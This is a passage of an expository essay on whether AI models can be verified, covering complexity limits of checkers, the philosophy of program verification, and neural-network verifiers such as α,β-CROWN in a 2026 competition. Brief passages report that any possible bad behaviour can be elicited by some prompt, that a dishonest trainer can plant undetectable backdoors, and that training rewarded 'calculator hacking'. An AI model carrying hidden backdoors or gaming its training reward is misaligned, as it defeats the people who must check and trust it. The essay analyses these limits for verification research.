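Results about how much computation checking takes are more relevant to deployed models, because these results don't depend on unlimited memory. Agarwal presents a trilemma in which no checker can be sound, complete and tractable, though any two of the three are possible. A tractable checker is one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Exact solvers are sound and complete but can take exponentially long. Interval bound propagation is sound and tractable but leaves some good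 networks uncertified. A checker that approves everything is complete and tractable but not sound.

Agarwal derives the trilemma from two barriers. The statistical barrier fails against a checker that can read the weights, but she doesn't need it. The other barrier, that no sound and complete checker is tractable, is already the whole trilemma. For ordinary neural networks, that barrier depends on a proof that checking them is NP-hard, so no fast method works in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The proof covers only the worst case, so many particular networks may still be quick to check.

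She classifies benchmarks, red-teaming and similar evaluations as fast but not sound, and as complete only relative to whatever score they use. Calling them complete is too generous, because a benchmark can fail a well-behaved model, for example by misclassifying a harmless answer.

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) concludes that if a model's behaviour is a mixture of good and bad components that differ enough from each other, then for any behaviour with a probability above zero, there is a prompt that will trigger it. Longer prompts can make the behaviour more likely. Training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it would therefore not protect against a determined attacker.

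Cryptography provides two further limits. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant hidden behaviour in a model that no efficient black-box test will detect. They also proved that for some simple kinds of model, even reading the weights doesn't reveal the behaviour. Amer and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Ball and colleagues, which shows under similar assumptions that a policy may have no efficient filter even when an exact but slow one exists.

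## Can software be verified in principle, according to philosophers?

Despite undecidability, computer scientists can prove that some programs meet their specifications, and they have published such proofs since the 1960s. But some philosophers and computer scientists think that these proofs give no good reason to trust the software, or that the proofs aren't about the software at all. They were mostly writing about programs designed by hand, but a proof about a large neural network would face the same objections, since it would probably be very long and would describe a calculation rather than the chips that carry it out.

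### Proofs that nobody reads

Mathematicians don't trust a theorem just because a proof has been published. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, give the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. They also describe an American and a Japanese group who announced contradictory results about the same topological object. The groups exchanged proofs, but neither found a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group reconsidered only after a third proof supported the Americans.

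According to De Millo and colleagues, mathematicians gain confidence in a proof as others restate it in their own terms, generalise the theorem and use it in other work. They argued that proofs about programs get none of this attention because they are long and dull. They described a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and returns to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". Nobody will read or reuse the proof, so the programmer has to take it on faith. They thought even this example was too optimistic, because they expected that real programs would never pass, and they pointed out that nobody had yet verified a working system.

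That prediction was wrong. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, list hardware components, compilers and parts of operating systems that people had verified by then. A computer had also checked a proof of the four-colour theorem, which Kempe had tried and failed to prove. Asperti and colleagues repeat an old comparison with compilers, which translate a programmer's code into processor instructions that nobody reads because people trust the compiler. Lipton, who co-wrote the 1979 paper, was still dealing with complaints about its tone in 2019. In *a polemical overreach*, Lipton (2019) reports that a colleague of the editor wanted to leave it out of a collection of classic papers.

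The comparison with compilers raises the question of why anyone should trust the verifier. A column in Communications of the ACM grants that proofs need a social process, but argues that this process can be confined to a small part of the verifier. The team that verified seL4, an operating system kernel, used a program called Isabelle, in which a small logical core checks every step of a proof. Experts can examine this core instead of the proofs. If the core is correct, a 20,000-line proof that passes is correct, even if a machine wrote it and nobody has read it.

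The core can't check whether the specification is what people wanted. A requirement begins as an informal idea, so the step from the idea to a formal statement is also informal, which De Millo and colleagues call a fundamental objection to verification. They mention the French national railway's payroll, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Asperti and colleagues reply that a correctness proof has always had two parts, a formal one that the program meets the specification and an informal one that the specification meets its users' expectations. This reply mostly agrees with De Millo and colleagues that the informal part is left to people. People must still read the specification, which is quick for a requirement like "never outputs this address". A formal version of "never helps anyone build a weapon" could be much longer and stranger than a specification of the railway's payroll.

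The 1979 paper also argued that a proof about one program does not help verify the next version, because changing a single line can break a program. This applies especially to AI models, since retraining a network usually changes most or all of its weights. If the proof is automatic, though, the developer can run the verifier again, and the objection becomes about how much computation that requires.

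### Theorems about physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer thought De Millo and colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), he distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which cause physical computers to do things. Mathematicians can prove theorems about algorithms, but we learn what a physical object will do only from experience, which never gives the certainty of a proof. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable and generally applicable method of guaranteeing a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

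Fetzer's article infuriated verification researchers. The bibliography of *Can Programs Be Verified?* (Rapaport, 2007) lists 14 letters about it from a single year. In one of them, *Editorial Process Verification*, ten computer scientists wrote that the article did not meet minimal standards of scholarship and that verification had never been meant to provide an absolute guarantee. However, Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field, had made the kind of claim Fetzer criticized. He wrote in 1969 that all the consequences of running a program could in principle be found "by means of purely deductive reasoning", though even he allowed for unreliable electronics elsewhere in the same paper.

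Other critics tried to refute Fetzer outright. Ladkin (2019), in a mailing-list post titled *Fetzer*, points out that if a specification is logically equivalent to "true", one step of logic proves that any real program meets it. This is a counterexample to the claim that nobody can prove anything about a real program, but it doesn't help an engineer, because a specification that every program meets doesn't rule out any faults.

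The logician Selmer Bringsjord argues that Fetzer's position is self-refuting, like using a rule of inference to argue that the same rule is invalid. One way to develop this objection is to note that Fetzer checked his own argument with a physical device, his brain. If the unreliability of physical things disqualifies a verified program, it should disqualify his argument too. This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty. But Fetzer could claim only that his argument is very likely to be right, and then he would have to let verifiers claim the same about their programs. The remaining disagreement is over how likely a verified program is to work.

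The logician Jon Barwise argues in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that mathematics applies to computers as it does to bridges. Engineers prove theorems about a mathematical description of a bridge, and the theorems hold for the bridge to the extent that the description fits it. Descriptions of computers fit unusually well because people designed the machines to match them. Barwise calls the failure to distinguish a thing from its mathematical description the "Fallacy of Identification". He thinks verifiers sometimes committed it by writing as though a theorem about the description were a theorem about the machine. Fetzer recognized the difference but treated it as fatal to verification, although it is no more fatal for computers than for the rest of applied mathematics.

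How much the gap matters is then an empirical question, and the evidence is mostly reassuring. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, says that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. The seL4 team still tests code the proof takes for granted, configurations it doesn't cover, the system's speed, and whether verified functions do what their designers intended. Researchers who looked for bugs in CompCert, a verified compiler, found them in its unverified parts. Paulson takes this as a sign that verified code is nearly free of bugs.

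But the gap can also be dangerous. In 2018, researchers disclosed the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which read secret data by exploiting shortcuts that processors take to save time. According to the column in Communications of the ACM, the logical description of the processor leaves out these shortcuts. A correct proof based on that description could still miss the attacks. Neural networks have a milder version of the same problem, because a proof that assumes exact arithmetic doesn't necessarily hold on a graphics processor that rounds its numbers.

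### How software became reliable anyway

By the 1990s the world depended on software that almost nobody had verified, and it worked much better than verification researchers had expected. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) admits that the pessimists, who had motivated much of the research in his field, were wrong. Programs still reached customers with one to ten errors per thousand lines, yet telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year. An analyst had reliably attributed several thousand deaths to dependence on computers, but software errors accounted for only about ten of them.

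Hoare credits ordinary engineering habits, such as having experienced colleagues review a design before anyone writes the code. He also thinks testing works because a good test checks the process that produced the software. If one car fails inspection, a well-run factory repairs it and also looks for the fault in the production line. So when a program passes a severe set of tests at the first attempt, the result is evidence about its makers' methods, which also produced the code that no test reached.

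Programmers often skip this and just fix each bug as it turns up. Hoare compares that to fighting mosquitoes by swatting the ones that bite, which doesn't work on mosquitoes but seems to work on software. He suggests that some bugs cause failures at once and that a larger number hardly ever cause any. The IBM study that Zhao cites fits this suggestion well, since about a third of the faults in it would almost never have caused a failure.

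This account is less comforting for AI models. Bugs that are harmless in ordinary use stop being harmless when attackers look for them. Fixing errors after release also requires that people survive them, which is a poor assumption for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. And when developers train a model to refuse one more harmful request, they usually treat that one failure without finding its cause. Hoare's better method would be to find out what in the training produced the failure. That is sometimes possible, as with calculator hacking, which the training had rewarded.

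Hoare thought proof played a small direct part in large projects but had supplied the concepts that engineers used to reason about their designs. Chip makers adopted automatic verification because they can't easily correct a chip after making it. According to the column in Communications of the ACM, how much verification is worth doing depends on its costs and benefits. Verification is probably worthwhile for an operating-system kernel but probably not for a dating app.

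### Infinitely many models

Symons and Horner claim to have a new proof that no method can verify all software, one that would hold even if the halting problem were solvable. They want a method to meet five conditions, or desiderata:

- D1: its work grows less than exponentially with the size of the software
- D2: it doesn't depend on inspiration
- D3: it can run automatically
- D4: it can handle programs that run at the same time
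- D5: it finishes in finite time

They accept that model checking, an automatic search through a system's states, meets all five in some cases. It has verified hardware circuits with at least $10^{50}$ states, and it found errors in a control system for protecting buildings against earthquakes. Their proof is meant to show that no method can meet D5 in every case.

The proof uses the word "model" in a sense that has nothing to do with AI. In logic, a model of a set of sentences is any structure in which they are all true. For example, "every element has a next element" is true of the whole numbers and also of the hours on a clock face, where 1 comes after 12. A homomorphism is a mapping from one structure to another that preserves the relations between elements. Symons and Horner say that software $S$ satisfies a specification $H$ only if every model of $H$ has a homomorphism to some model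 of $S$:

$$S \text{ satisfies } H \;\Rightarrow\; \text{for every model } M \text{ of } H \text{ there is a model } N \text{ of } S \text{ with } M \to N.$$

Suppose the specification requires the software to do arithmetic. Symons and Horner need only Robinson arithmetic, a short list of axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication. The standard model of these axioms is the familiar numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. But the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a basic result of logic, implies that the axioms have infinitely many other models. These non-standard models contain the familiar numbers plus extra elements, and some have more elements than even an infinite list could include.

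According to the proof, we can't assume anything about the software in advance because programmers make mistakes. A verifier must therefore check separately that each model of the specification maps to a model of the software. If each check takes at least a fixed time $t_{\min} > 0$, infinitely many checks take infinite time, and D5 fails.

A reviewer of the paper objected that the non-standard models don't matter. The reviewer claimed that all models of Robinson arithmetic are elementarily equivalent, meaning that exactly the same sentences are true in each, so it's enough to check one. This claim is too strong, because the axioms are too weak to settle whether $x + y$ always equals $y + x$, which is true in some models and false in others. However, the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem does provide infinitely many larger models in which exactly the same sentences are true as in the standard one,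 and the objection works for those.

Symons and Horner give two answers. First, they are interested in all possible specifications, and they know of no reason in principle why a specification couldn't require the software to match every model, however strange. Second, they say elementary equivalence is too weak a standard, since two infinite models can agree on every sentence of a formal language and still have different structures. Both statements are true, but neither shows that this difference matters, since no requirement written in that language can be true in one such model and false in the other.

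A more basic problem with the proof is that it infers infinite time from infinitely many models. A sentence proved from axioms is true in all their models at once. For example, mathematicians can prove $2 + 2 = 4$ from Robinson's axioms in a few lines, and the result is then true in every model, including those with too many elements to list. If they had to check models one at a time, they couldn't prove anything about arithmetic. The same reasoning would imply that no one can prove that a guard never releases the forbidden address, because there are infinitely many possible texts. Verifiers normally prove a sentence about one intended meaning of the specification, without going through its models.

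The condition about homomorphisms is also too strict. Suppose a specification requires only that a program return a whole number larger than its input. A program that adds one to its input satisfies this specification. But the specification also has a model in which the output is always two more than the input, and that model has no homomorphism to any model of a program that adds one. Read literally, the condition would classify a correct program as incorrect because the program doesn't do everything the specification allows.

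Real software usually doesn't implement Robinson arithmetic. One axiom of Robinson arithmetic is that adding one never gives zero, but adding one to the largest unsigned 64-bit number on an ordinary processor does. A specification of what the processor should do with 64-bit numbers describes a finite structure, so Intel's engineers could verify a divider without considering non-standard numbers.

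Symons and Horner offer a variant of the proof that is supposed to need only standard models. Gödel showed that there is a sentence $G$ that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. Adding $G$ to the axioms gives one consistent theory, and adding its negation gives another. Symons and Horner take a model of each, then repeat the process to get infinitely many different models. They describe all of these as standard, which appears to be wrong. There is only one standard model, apart from changes of labels, and every sentence is either true or false in it, so it can't be a model of both $G$ and not-$G$. $G$ is true of the ordinary numbers, so any model in which it is false must contain extra elements, or use "plus" and "times" to mean something else.

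So the proof fails, but its conclusion is correct, because Turing's theorem already rules out a general method of verifying software. Symons and Horner acknowledge that probably no working verification researcher has the ambition they argue against. They wanted philosophers discussing science or ethics to stop assuming that error-free software is available, which is sound advice even without the proof.

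### Is advanced AI unverifiable?

In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concentrates on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that where the survival of humanity is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". He makes an exception for simple systems, such as a noughts-and-crosses program that doesn't learn, which he says we can verify from their source code.

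In a 2017 paper on what he calls verifier theory, Yampolskiy introduced "unverifiability" as a general limit on proofs, software and intelligent agents. His main reason is that any verifier, whether a mathematician or a program, could be faulty, so it needs another verifier to check it, which then needs checking too. Each check in this regress can increase our confidence, but none can make us certain.

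The regress is real, but it also applies to the noughts-and-crosses program, since somebody or something has to check that program too. If we can verify it despite the regress, the regress can't be what makes advanced AI unverifiable. In practice, the regress also stops mattering quite early. Many people can inspect a small proof checker like Isabelle's core, and the doubt that remains afterward is tiny compared with the doubt left by a few million passed tests. Someone who rejects both methods because neither gives certainty has no basis for choosing between them.

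Self-improvement is a better reason for pessimism. A proof about one set of weights doesn't cover the weights that replace them, and if a system rewrote itself faster than anyone could verify the results, its current weights would always be unverified. Developers could require a proof before each change takes effect, but then they would need a specification that still made sense for a much more capable system. For models that don't rewrite themselves, the difficulty arises only when a developer releases a new version.

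### Trust without full verification

Scientists who rely on a computer simulation that nobody has fully checked may not understand what they are relying on. In the 2000s, the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave this problem its usual name, epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all the elements of the process that are relevant to whether its results are justified. It is essentially opaque if the person, given the kind of being they are, cannot know them all. Someone who read one weight per second would need more than 220 years to read a model with seven billion weights, and would probably understand the model's answers no better afterward.

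Humphreys also argued that philosophers had paid too much attention to what is possible in principle. Scientists can do only what real people can do with the computers they have, so it doesn't help them that an ideal being with unlimited time could check a calculation. Testing a language model on every prompt is likewise possible in principle, but that is of no practical use. Fetzer's argument involves the reverse case, since certainty about a physical chip is impossible in principle, but engineers verify chips in practice and the chips nearly always work.

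Whether a system is opaque does not determine whether it can be verified. The small network that adds numbers from 0 to 112 may be completely opaque to the person testing it, but an ordinary laptop can verify it by trying every input. By contrast, any programmer can understand every line of the program that searches for exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture, yet nobody knows whether it would do harm if it ran for long enough.

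In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism, a way to justify trust in opaque systems. It builds on a theory of knowledge associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. For example, people can know that there is a tree in front of them without understanding how their eyes work. Similarly, Durán and Formanek argue, scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's result without knowing every step, provided the simulation is reliable. They count four things as evidence of reliability: verification and comparison with the world, agreement between different models, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement.

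Scientists seem to work in roughly this way. Kadowaki (2022), in *Challenges in the Epistemology of Large-Scale Simulation*, examines simulations of how galaxies form, a process too slow to watch. The standard advice in engineering textbooks is to verify that a simulation solves its equations accurately before comparing its results with observations. Otherwise an error in the arithmetic might cancel out an error in the physics. Kadowaki surveyed two decades of these simulations and didn't find the steady build-up of verification tests one would expect if researchers followed this advice. Researchers also used the tests to explore how different ways of writing the code behave. Kadowaki argues that a collection of different simulations can support conclusions that no single one could.

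Agreement among language models is weaker evidence. Developers train many of them on overlapping text with similar methods, so several models may share a mistake, much as separately written programs failed together in the experiments that Butler and Finelli discuss. Reliabilism also requires someone to decide which process has to be reliable. A model could be very reliable overall but unreliable on questions about rare diseases or prompts written by attackers. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it is the same problem as choosing an operational profile for software testing.

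The theory is also difficult to use for deciding whether a model is safe to release. If a model is right 99.9% of the time, a user has good reason to believe its next answer. But at a billion uses a day, it gives a million wrong answers daily. So a process that is reliable enough to justify believing one output can still be too unreliable to justify deploying the system, especially if some of its errors are catastrophic.

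In 2019, John Symons and Ramón Alvarado took a more cautious view of simulations. They argued that scientists shouldn't trust simulations by default, as people usually trust their eyes or each other's word, and that trust has to rest on empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory. In practice, their criteria are close to Durán and Formanek's list. The two pairs differ mainly on whether people must be able to give the reasons for their trust or whether it's enough that the process is reliable.

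That difference matters more for the AI models that philosophers have written about since 2025. In a 2025 paper, Durán extended computational reliabilism to algorithms in general, having already applied it to medical AI with the bioethicist Karin Jongsma. Arvan would object that a model's good record is also consistent with rules that would make it misbehave later. A reliabilist can answer that users don't have to rule out every such rule, because their trust is justified as long as the model really is reliable. This may be a satisfactory account of what users know, but it doesn't much help a regulator, who has to decide whether the model is reliable in the first place. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose extracting explanations from inside a network, which would give a regulator reasons to examine, if networks turn out to contain them.

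## How much can be proved about a particular neural network?

A regulator who wants more than a good track record can ask for a proof about the network itself. Programs that attempt such proofs read the network's weights and treat it as a mathematical function. They deal with one trained network at a time, so the undecidability of questions about all programs doesn't stop them, but the amount of computation required often does.

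Let $f$ be the function the network computes, $X$ a set of inputs and $Y$ the set of acceptable outputs. The verifier has to establish that

$$\forall x \in X:\; f(x) \in Y.$$

*On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) explains that verifiers usually search for a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$. If a verifier proves that no such input exists, the property holds. It may also run out of time and return "unknown".

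Researchers most often try to prove local robustness, meaning that small changes to one known input $x_0$ don't change the network's answer:

$$\|x-x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{label}(x) = \text{label}(x_0).$$

The left-hand side means that no single number in the input changes by more than $\epsilon$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can stay the same or move one step up or down on its scale of 255 steps, there are more than $10^{1,465}$ possible images. A single proof covers all of these images but no others.

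Some properties cover much larger regions. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 45 small networks, known as ACAS Xu, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers about the two aircraft as input. One property covers every situation in which the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

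### Every neuron can double the cases

Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A ReLU neuron is therefore either on or off. Once a verifier has fixed which neurons are on, the network is linear, and a standard method called linear programming finds its worst output quickly. But $n$ neurons have $2^n$ possible on-off patterns. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so it has $2^{300}$ possible patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

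Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking such networks is NP-complete, a result on which Agarwal's trilemma relies. The first half of the proof is that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it. The second half shows that a network can encode a logic puzzle. For the clause "A or B or not C", with 1 for true and 0 for false, let $s = a + b + (1-c)$. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-s)$ is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. A network that adds up one such neuron per clause outputs 0 only if every clause is true. Two more neurons per variable can detect inputs other than 0 and 1, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2a-1)$ is positive when $a$ is strictly between 0 and 1. A verifier that could always quickly determine whether the network can output 0 on valid inputs could therefore also quickly solve any such puzzle, which is impossible unless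 P = NP.

In practice, verifiers can solve many such puzzles. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from them in much this way, with up to 100 variables, and four of the 13 tools solved all 100. Also, not every pattern of neurons is possible. In Agarwal's network with two inputs and 32 neurons, at most 529 of the $2^{32}$ (about four billion) patterns can occur. Most of the progress in this field has come from ruling out huge numbers of patterns at once.

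### A bound worked out by hand

Consider a network with one input $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, two neurons and the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

Suppose the specification requires that $y$ never exceed 1.5. The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which works out a range for each neuron and combines the ranges. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ each lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to show whether the specification holds. The actual maximum is 1, because the two neurons share an input and can't both be active, but interval arithmetic ignores that connection.

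The method is sound because the range it computes always contains every actual output. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states more generally that if an over-approximation of the network satisfies a property, the network must satisfy it too. The reverse doesn't hold, so the method is incomplete, and here it fails to verify a network that meets its specification.

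Splitting the input range at zero fixes this. If $x$ is between $-1$ and 0, the first neuron is off and the second is at most 1, so $y$ is at most 1. If $x$ is between 0 and 1, the second neuron is off and the first is at most 1, so $y$ is again at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so the specification holds.

Better bounds can avoid the split. Between $-1$ and $1$, the graph of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ never rises above the straight line from $(-1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, and the other neuron has a mirror-image line:

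$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le \frac{x+1}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \le \frac{1-x}{2}.$$

Adding the two makes $x$ cancel and gives $y \le 1$, which is exact. Lines work better than ranges here because they still contain $x$, so the bound reflects that the neurons depend on the same number. Passing such bounds through a network layer by layer is called bound propagation.

To bound the smallest possible output, the verifier has to choose a line that lies below each ReLU. $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is at least $ax$ for any slope $a$ from 0 to 1, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is at least $-bx$ for any such $b$, so $y \ge (a-b)x$. With $a=1$ and $b=0$, this shows only that $y$ is at least $-1$. With equal slopes, it gives the correct answer, 0. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes with gradient ascent, the kind of step-by-step adjustment that developers use in training. The α in its name refers to these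 slopes.

In a deep network, the slack from each layer feeds into the next, so even well-chosen lines may not settle whether the property holds. α,β-CROWN then uses branch-and-bound. It splits the problem into two cases, computes new bounds for each, drops every case in which the bounds prove the property, and splits the rest again. The β refers to how it includes the splits in the bounds. A verifier can split the input region itself into smaller boxes when there are only five inputs, but halving each of 3,072 inputs once would create $2^{3,072}$ boxes, so verifiers for image networks usually split on whether a particular neuron is on or off. Many neurons need no split, because the bounds already show that they are always on or always off in the region. Smaller regions have more of these neurons, which is one reason why small changes to an input are much easier to verify than large ones.

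The competition results show that splitting helps. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool, computes its bounds with the same software library as α,β-CROWN but never splits. On the collision-avoidance networks, it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139.

### What verifiers proved in 2026

The competition's organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, which ranged from 20 seconds to about 20 minutes in the main track. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in the previous year's contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94%, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. It ran on a machine with one graphics processor. Its results on six of the 24 sets of problems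 show how much they varied:

| Networks | Weights | Time limit | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
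| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94% is a better measure of the tools than of networks in general, because nearly a third of the problems concern the tiny text classifiers and some proposers removed problems that were too easy, such as the CIFAR-100 images that a basic version of CROWN could verify.

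Progress on a fixed problem has nevertheless been fast. When Katz and colleagues first checked the collision-avoidance networks, runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them.

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property it was given about VGGNet-16, which has 138 million weights, but left more than a third of the problems undecided for vision transformers nearly 2,000 times smaller. The VGGNet-16 properties covered changes ranging from a single pixel to slight changes in all 150,528 numbers in the image. Difficulty probably depends less on the number of weights than on which operations the network uses and how many neurons could be either on or off under the allowed changes.

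Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but it then usually makes more mistakes. Ladner and colleagues report on six state-of-the-art image classifiers trained this way. The best of them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, classifies 85.4% of the test images correctly. For 60.3%, the verifier could also prove that no change of up to 2 steps in 255 alters the answer. A narrower version is less accurate, at 83.5%, but has a higher proven share, 66.0%. If the allowed change is 8 steps, the proven share is only about 35%. Across the six networks, α,β-CROWN reached the 1,000-second time limit on 2,994 of 60,000 images, so even networks trained for verification can take too long to verify fully.

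### Mistakes in the verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program and may have bugs. The competition penalises wrong answers heavily, but Ladner and colleagues point out that usually nobody knows the right answer in advance. A working counterexample from another tool exposes a false proof, but if no tool finds one, the error can go unnoticed. Some problem sets therefore contain hidden counterexamples or answers fixed in advance. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer in the main track, on a set designed to catch such errors. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

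The table shows that ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. But the set's proposers had filtered out images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT came tenth overall and had ten penalised answers on other sets. Its 200 proofs may all be correct, but the competition doesn't establish that.

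Vibecheck came second. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it settled 3,108 problems without a penalty. Nobody would have to trust such a tool if it wrote out each proof for a small, separate program to check, much as Isabelle's core checks the proofs about seL4. The organisers eventually want to require tools to write out such proofs.

Rounding adds a smaller doubt, because an input very close to the boundary can count as a violation on one machine but not on another. In 2026 the organisers fixed the software that checks counterexamples. If a violation depends on an output tolerance of 0.0001, they don't let it overturn another tool's proof.

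### What attention adds

Dolcetti and colleagues say that the competition's networks have between a few hundred and a few million weights, while new language models can have hundreds of billions. Their upper figure leaves out VGGNet-16, which is larger, but a model with 500 billion weights would still be about 3,600 times the size of that network. Its weights alone would take up around 40 times the memory of the graphics processor that α,β-CROWN used. VGGNet-16 also produces its answer in a single pass, whereas a language model needs one for each token of its reply.

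Language models are also nearly all transformers, which use an operation called attention to combine information from different tokens. For each token, attention computes a score $s_i$ for every token it can draw on. A function called softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the output is an average of the tokens' values $v_i$ weighted by those shares:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i p_i v_i.$$

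Attention is harder to bound than ReLU. The attention scores are products of two quantities that both depend on the input, and the shares computed from them then multiply values that also depend on it. A verifier can make a ReLU exactly linear by splitting it into two cases, on and off, but no finite number of splits makes a product of two varying quantities linear. The verifier can only keep shrinking the region it considers until the remaining error is small enough.

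Interval arithmetic also ignores how quantities depend on each other, as it did in the hand-worked example. Suppose two tokens each have a value of exactly 1 and a share between 0.3 and 0.7. Since the shares add up to 1, the output is always 1, but interval arithmetic treats the shares as unrelated and gives a range from 0.6 to 1.4. In a large model, this happens in dozens of layers, and each layer starts from the inflated ranges of the one before.

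The two vision transformers in the competition are therefore very small. They have two and three layers and classify only about 60% of images correctly. They also use a normalisation step whose numbers are fixed after training, instead of the usual one, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input. The properties allow each pixel value to change by one step in 255.

### Complexity of checking transformers

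The theoretical limits also look worse for transformers. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024), Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange study whether a given transformer encoder (a transformer that computes an output from a text without writing a reply) accepts any input at all. A verifier faces the same problem when it looks for a counterexample. The paper shows that the problem is undecidable for the idealised encoders that theorists usually study. It is decidable for encoders that use fixed-width numbers, as all real ones do, but in some of those cases it is still NEXPTIME-hard.

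NEXPTIME is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Unlike NP-hardness, NEXPTIME-hardness rules out a fast general method without assuming that P and NP differ, because some problems in NEXPTIME provably have no fast method.

These results probably overstate the difficulty for a model with a modest limit on the length of its prompts and replies. If the model always picks the most likely token and its arithmetic is repeatable, one run is enough to check a proposed counterexample, so the problem is back in NP. Agarwal likewise treats NP-hardness as the relevant limit for deployed language models.

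### The largest proofs about language

In the competition's text problems, the verifier checks a classifier with 4,000 weights rather than a language model. A separate language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, which the classifier uses to sort the sentence into one of two classes. One classifier recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, which European law requires chatbots to disclose. The other deals with medical questions. For each sentence in a set, the proposers generated versions with misspellings, changed words and new phrasing. They treated each version's 30 numbers as a point and drew the smallest box that contains all the points. The verifier has to determine whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

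α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and refuted it for the other 662, so even these tiny classifiers lacked the property more often than not. But many of the counterexamples may be harmless, because most points in a box don't correspond to any sentence. The proofs have the opposite weakness, since a new way of phrasing the question could land outside the box. They also take for granted the language model that turned the sentences into numbers. The proposers suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger systems. Such a filter would be a guard with a proof about part of its behaviour.

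Work on actual language models has mostly used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its smallest version has 124 million weights in 12 layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of GPT-2's attention in the first two layers. In the second layer, its method certified 47.9% of 480 queries for changes of size 0.001 in the numbers that represent the text, compared with 0.2% for CROWN. The paper also reports results for the second layer of GPT-2 medium, a larger version.

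Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify every layer of GPT-2 separately. They bound how much a simpler, more readable network can differ from each layer when someone replaces words with synonyms. Listing every combination of synonyms would take too long, so they represent each word by the smallest convex region containing the numerical forms of all its synonyms, which lets one region cover every combination. Current verifiers cannot yet carry this region through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff build a new region at each layer from examples. Their bounds therefore don't combine into a guarantee from the prompt to the reply.

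They also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next word in 21% of cases. Even a better verifier couldn't prove that the prediction stays the same in those cases, because it changes. A different next word isn't necessarily a worse one, so exact robustness may be the wrong requirement for a model that writes text. Dolcetti and colleagues suggest requiring a similar output instead, but that means defining "similar".

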